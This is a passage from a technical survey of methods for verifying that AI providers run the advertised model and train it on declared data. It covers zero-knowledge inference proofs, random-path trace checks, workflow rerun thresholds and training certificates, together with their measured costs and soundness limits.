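The guarantee applies to the whole-number version of the model, which isn't quite the model people have tested. On a set of Wikipedia texts, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. The difference was smaller on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, where the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

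Sable's proofs also reveal information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights. It handles about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, and it does not cover random sampling. FlashProve's commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit, and its prover never reads the parts of the model that a request doesn't use.

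Proofs are much slower on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, both tiny models by current standards.

### Checking a random path

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give up the proof of every step. In their protocol, from March 2026, the client checks only a small part of the computation. It starts with a public commitment to the correct weights and then runs as follows:

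1. The provider runs the model and records the activation (output value) of every neuron. It sends the client the reply and a commitment to this record, the execution trace.
2. The client sends random numbers. They select a neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. The provider opens the entries the client needs. For each neuron on the path, these are its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
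4. The client checks that the entries match the two commitments and recalculates each activation on the path. It accepts if every value agrees.

For a neuron j, the client checks that

a_j = φ(sum of w_ij · a_i over all neurons i that feed into j),

where a is an activation, w a weight and φ a fixed function. The path must be unpredictable until the provider has committed to the trace.

Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models usually show up only in the later layers. Checking one random neuron would be simpler than checking a path, but a neuron in an early layer would often pass even if the provider had used a different model. A path crosses every layer and ends at the customer's own input, which the provider cannot change.

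They define two kinds of soundness. Both average over models and questions drawn from stated distributions and count only outputs that differ from the correct one by more than a chosen amount.

- **Full soundness** limits the probability that any prover gets such an output accepted, even one that makes up the output and the trace.
- **Other-model soundness** gives the same limit only for a provider that runs a different model from a stated family and commits to that model's real trace.

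Other-model soundness protects against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, but not against one that wants to alter a particular reply. Anchuri and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for other-model soundness. Models with clearly different outputs must nearly always have clearly different traces, and the client's test must be able to detect this difference. The soundness error is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities.

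The table compares running times and proof sizes with those of full proofs. Anchuri and colleagues timed the 2024 system zkLLM on their own machine but took its proof size from the original paper.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Random path | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms | about 3.4 MB | 12.44 ms |

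The comparison with zkLLM overstates the current gap, because Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. The random path still takes much less time than either.

### What the path experiments measured

In one experiment, the advertised model told dogs from cats and the substitute told dogs from squirrels. The researchers gave both models 3,522 pictures of dogs and drew 50 paths for each. At each neuron, they compared the advertised model's activation with the activation that model's weights would produce from the substitute's activations in the previous layer. The average difference along a path was never below 0.070. In a second experiment, they compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version on 25 texts. The average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

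These numbers show that the traces differ, which is the theorem's first condition. They are less direct evidence for the second condition, because the client does not know the advertised model's true activations and so can't calculate these differences. It can only check whether the submitted activations are consistent with each other and with the committed weights.

Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B using two general strategies. They counted an attempt as a failure if its activations stayed measurably different from the true ones. All the attempts failed, and the smallest difference was 0.031. They warn that stronger attacks may exist.

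They also identify a limit that no experiment with natural substitutes would reveal. If a layer has N neurons and the trace is wrong at only one of them, a random path finds the error with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, checking one path gives a soundness error above 99.9%. A 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, they would total about 42 GB, three times the size of the model's weights, unless the paths share entries.

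Full soundness for language models therefore remains an open problem. The researchers also leave quantized models and provers that adapt to the test for later work. Rounding errors in quantized models could hide a false value, and this gap is important because a quantized copy is one of the cheapest substitutes a provider could use.

A low detection rate may still deter routine substitution if the penalty is high, because clients will eventually catch a provider that does it often. But a low detection rate offers a client little protection if one altered reply would do serious harm.

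The client can get a much stronger guarantee by using two providers, if at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the providers commit to their traces and repeatedly halve the disputed part. A trace of 50 million values takes about 26 rounds, after which the client recalculates a single activation. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the client always accepts the correct claim if the hash function is secure. But two honest providers must get exactly the same values, which ordinary rounded arithmetic doesn't ensure.

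### Running the workflow again

Many AI systems combine model calls with searches and other tools, and an honest provider may get a different output each time it runs the same workflow. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, September 2026) tested a protocol for such workflows. For each stage, the provider records hashes of the input, the output and the checking rule on a public ledger. Anyone who doubts the output can rerun the stage several times and measure how far the claimed output is from each new one. They accept the claimed output if the median distance is below a threshold.

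The tests used answers by Claude Sonnet 5 to questions from a public dataset. A small language model measured the distance in meaning between two answers. Alimoğlu used half of the questions to choose a distance threshold of 0.608. On the other half, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

The next table shows how often the challenger rejected claimed answers. The last column uses a different rule, whose threshold depends on how much the new answers vary.

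| Claimed answer | Median distance | Rejected, one new run | Rejected, five new runs | Rejected, variable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.088 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Copied from an unrelated question | 0.967 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Confident but false, same question | 0.240 | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False, aimed at the variable threshold | 0.255 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

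With the fixed threshold, the challenger caught every unrelated answer but almost no false answers that were on topic. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles, yet its distance from the correct answer was only 0.115. The distance was small because the measure compares what two texts are about, and reversing a fact does not change the subject.

More runs do not solve this problem, because they make the estimate of the distance more precise without changing the distance itself. If a false answer's typical distance is 0.24 and the threshold is 0.608, extra runs only make its acceptance more certain.

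The fixed threshold is so loose because it has to accept honest answers to the questions on which the model varies most. For most questions, it is far too generous. The variable rule instead accepts an answer if

median distance to the new runs ≤ μ + σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between the new runs. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the threshold is close to zero. A provider also can't know the threshold exactly when it commits to an answer, because the challenger has not yet made the new runs.

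A better fixed threshold would help less. The best one that rejected no honest answers was 0.437, and it caught only 9 of the 29 false answers. Alimoğlu found it by looking at the test results, which is impossible in real use. The variable rule needs enough runs for the challenger to estimate the variation. With three runs instead of five, the rule wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers.

These are small samples from one workflow, and the answer about the battles passed under both rules. Passing shows only that the provider's answer resembles what the workflow would produce, not that the provider ran the workflow.

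### Certificates for training

A provider may run the advertised weights and still mislead customers about how it trained them. For example, it may have trained the model on questions from a public test, which would inflate the model's score. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) introduces a certificate that a model was trained on the declared data with the declared program.

A prover program runs alongside the training program, and the two may collude. Both are computationally bounded, so they cannot break the hashes or signatures. For each update to the model, the system does the following:

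1. It records hashes of the training data and fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer state, the running values that the training method keeps between updates.
2. It records new fingerprints after the update.
3. It derives a random number from the record, which selects the update for replay with probability 1%.
4. If the update is selected, the prover runs the declared program again from the same starting point and compares the results.
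5. It signs the record and links it to the one before.

The verifier checks the links, the signatures, the results of the replays and the match with the final model. It can also test whether a given passage was in the recorded data. The system limits the size of the training program, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data inside it.

Liu and Sharma prove that honest training always passes. If each invalid update escapes detection with probability at most e, then k of them all escape with probability at most eᵏ. An invalid update that changes the optimizer state escapes only if the system does not replay it, and the system replays 1% of updates, so e is 0.99. A single such update will probably escape, but the chance that 300 all escape is less than 5%. If the prover used more computation to replay 5% of updates, the chance would be less than 5% with only 59 invalid updates.

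The proven bound is much weaker for a change that affects only a few weights and doesn't change the optimizer state. The fingerprint of a weight matrix is its product with a fixed, narrower matrix. If the narrower matrix has l columns, a change that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in some row. A replay compares only one randomly chosen weight. If 2,000 of two billion weights are wrong, a replay has about a one-in-a-million chance of checking a wrong one, and only 1% of updates are replayed.

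The evidence against such hidden changes is therefore mainly experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but every modified model they reported could be detected from its fingerprint. They also tested adding, removing or replacing training data. Replaying 1% of updates almost always detected data changes of a size that earlier research had found large enough to corrupt a model. They spread these changes evenly over the training run, which makes random replays more likely to find them than if they were concentrated in a few updates.

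Producing the certificate takes little extra time or memory. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. By comparison, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a cryptographic proof of training, needs 130.6 seconds of proving time for a single 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion parameters.

The guarantee holds only if one part of the prover, the attestor, remains honest. The attestor signs the records and holds the secret keys, but it runs on the trainer's own machine. The formal proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that the attestor ran correctly, but the practical version relies on disguised code that the trainer supposedly cannot copy, alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and they describe their protection against tampering with the surrounding Python code as "best-effort". The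 certificate also covers only the updates after the starting point, so it cannot show what data went into the weights if the trainer began with an existing model.
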